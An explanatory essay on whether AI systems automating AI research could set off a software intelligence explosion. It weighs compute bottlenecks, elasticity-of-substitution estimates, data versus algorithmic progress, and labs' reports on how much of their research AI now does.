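AI agents' progress can stall even on work that is easy to check. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% speedup took about $2,500 of their labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but they had nearly stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how far agents can get.

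Progress could keep accelerating after an initial spurt. Greenblatt expects AI systems to take over the rest of AI research along with the data work, which would make pretraining more efficient too. Acceleration would then continue if they eased the next bottleneck before the gains from easing the last one ran out.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. To test a new batch of environments, for example, they may train a model on it and check whether the model improves on other tasks. If a lab gets millions of AI researchers but no more chips, its progress depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

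Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For research compute $K$ and research labor $L$, the total research effort $F$ is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If $\sigma$ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. If $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, additional labor helps, but compute sets a ceiling on total effort. If $\sigma$ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling.

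Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labs can easily substitute compute for labor, they should use much more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. The study has 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

The result depends on which input is paired with labor. If it is raw compute, $\sigma$ is 2.58, so labor and compute can easily replace each other. A software-only explosion is then possible if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

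The second version of the model counts experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. These get more expensive as the largest models grow, even if each unit of compute gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, a lab with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for its experiments. Progress on fixed compute could then accelerate only if earlier discoveries made later ones easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

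Both versions start from the fact that chips got much cheaper relative to wages and labs used far more compute per employee. In the first, labs bought more of something that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace labor. In the second, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

The data on compute are also too rough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, a ratio taken from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, even though the second version uses that number as its input. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training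 runs. The estimates of $\sigma$ would still hold if the ratio was wrong but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time.

A lab could get better evidence by randomly varying how much labor and experimental compute each team gets, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They also suggest the easier option of asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

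### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the pace of progress may have a limit, but one high enough to matter only late in the process. He assumes that labor and compute are equally important and calculates the maximum pace for different values of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is about 0.83, unlimited AI labor would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. If it is about 0.71, close to an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing, the limit would be about six times today's pace.

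The table uses his assumptions to show how the pace changes as labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10× labor | 1,000× labor | 100,000× labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | about 32,000× | no limit |

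With ten times as much labor, it hardly matters whether the elasticity is 0.83 or 1. With 1,000 times as much, the results for the two elasticities differ by a factor of three, so the ceiling starts to slow progress well before the lab gets close to it. These figures also leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which could slow progress even below the ceiling.

Davidson thinks the true elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that estimates from other industries measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would also become smarter and think faster. They could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let a lab run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Finally, it would be enough for one route to better AI to avoid the compute limit,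 and he mentions a possible one, a data flywheel in which better models produce better data.

He also disputes the argument that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago. If they were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

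That argument is weaker if growing compute produced some of the progress. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Ho notes that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A lab with fixed hardware would stop getting these additional gains.

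Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. It is unclear how many such algorithms exist.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute limits at 10–40%, and Ho puts the chance of a similar event at about 15%. Both estimates are for a gain of at least 100,000-fold from software within a year, so neither rules out a smaller speedup.

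### How much of past progress was better data?

Automating environment construction can add more to software progress if better data has accounted for much of that progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that it has. His main example is Qwen3, which is much more capable than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much more closely targeted at the skills people want. He bases the argument mainly on experience in the field, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

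*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small-scale experiments. Switching from the oldest to the newest text made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while switching from the oldest to the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the factor of 44 from multiplying the two separate gains.

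The largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of Ord's estimate for pretraining a reasoning model. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less capacity for the rest. Larger models may do better with more text of lower quality, and some design improvements help mainly by making large runs possible. So the share of progress due to data may be lower for leading models.

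The experiments also didn't test RL environments. Most of the newer text collections are better selections from the same public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much labs can improve the selection. Labs can keep building new environments, although these may repeat what the model already knows.

Ho finds it plausible that better data explains most software progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for the changes in their designs to explain. Larger training runs could explain part of the gap. But capabilities also rose in the year before his February 2026 article, when training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains that rise more easily. He raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion "just by building better RL environments",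 though he doesn't know how realistic it is.

The overall speedup depends on how much of software progress comes from data. Suppose AI systems speed up progress in data fivefold and leave the pace of progress in algorithms unchanged. Software progress as a whole would then be 3.7 times as fast if data accounts for two-thirds of it, and 2.3 times as fast if data accounts for one-third. The gain would be smaller in both cases if automated construction speeds up only the part of data progress that comes from environments.

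Millidge thought the same evidence, the need for so many expert-written examples and environments, was a reason to expect human-level AI later, because covering every skill this way would be slow and expensive. Automated construction would weaken this argument wherever it doesn't need the experts. Greenblatt similarly said of the text experiments that researchers found many of the improvements by training on different data and comparing the results, and that automated researchers could do the same.

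### New skills or cheaper research?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the feedback from AI into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of compute on those tasks.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the lab gets a huge amount done on automated tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same compute over more tasks, so it gets less done on each one.

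Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. The number must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli measures capability by how far it raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research, and estimates 3.45 for it. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are uncertain and come from past AI development.

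A more robust result is that efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the draws. An environment that teaches a model a new research skill mainly raises capability, which is probably not the bottleneck. A lab that wants its self-built environments to speed up its research might therefore benefit more from ones that raise efficiency by teaching the model to do familiar research better or with fewer tokens.

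Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training. A lab could therefore meet both conditions and still run into the limits that Whitfill and Wu studied.

### What labs report about automated research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This rise doesn't mean that research sped up by a similar amount. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The total gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

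In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code) had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Token use by its internal agents grew about 22-fold. OpenAI notes that these figures alone don't measure research progress.

They do suggest that AI labor has become valuable enough to compete with experiments for compute. If a lab's hardware is fixed, every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments or training. The lab then has to find the best split between these uses, and adding more AI researchers than that would slow progress.

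The same growth makes the return to research harder to estimate. If research effort is rising quickly because labs run many more agents, but efficiency keeps improving at its old pace, each unit of effort produces less progress. Cunningham and colleagues left this recent increase out of their calculation because no lab has published how it divides its research spending. They list that division among the most useful things labs could publish, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

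### Acceleration in some fields or in all?

The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. Progress in algorithms could accelerate while the economy hardly changed.

For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency starts to improve twice as fast, but each improvement adds only half as much to a model's ability to run a business. That ability would then improve at the same pace as before. This could happen if improving it further required data that no algorithm could supply.

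If AI systems build their own environments, progress is likely to be uneven in this way, because they do so most reliably in software and mathematics, which are also close to the skills used to improve algorithms.

Some AI research, such as optimizing a program, is easy to check, but choosing a research direction isn't. Cunningham and colleagues think that agents could make steady progress on benchmarks but still be poor at finding major breakthroughs. In that case, only the easily checked parts of AI research would speed up, and the rest would eventually limit overall progress.

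Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. A system trying to improve a benchmark score might discover the kind of efficient learning algorithm that Davidson expects to let AI do other jobs.

Broad progress would also make models more useful, so labs would earn more from them and have more to spend on chips and data to improve the next models. The assumption of fixed hardware excludes this feedback loop. A lab whose models improved only at AI research would earn less this way and depend more on investors to pay for its next chips.
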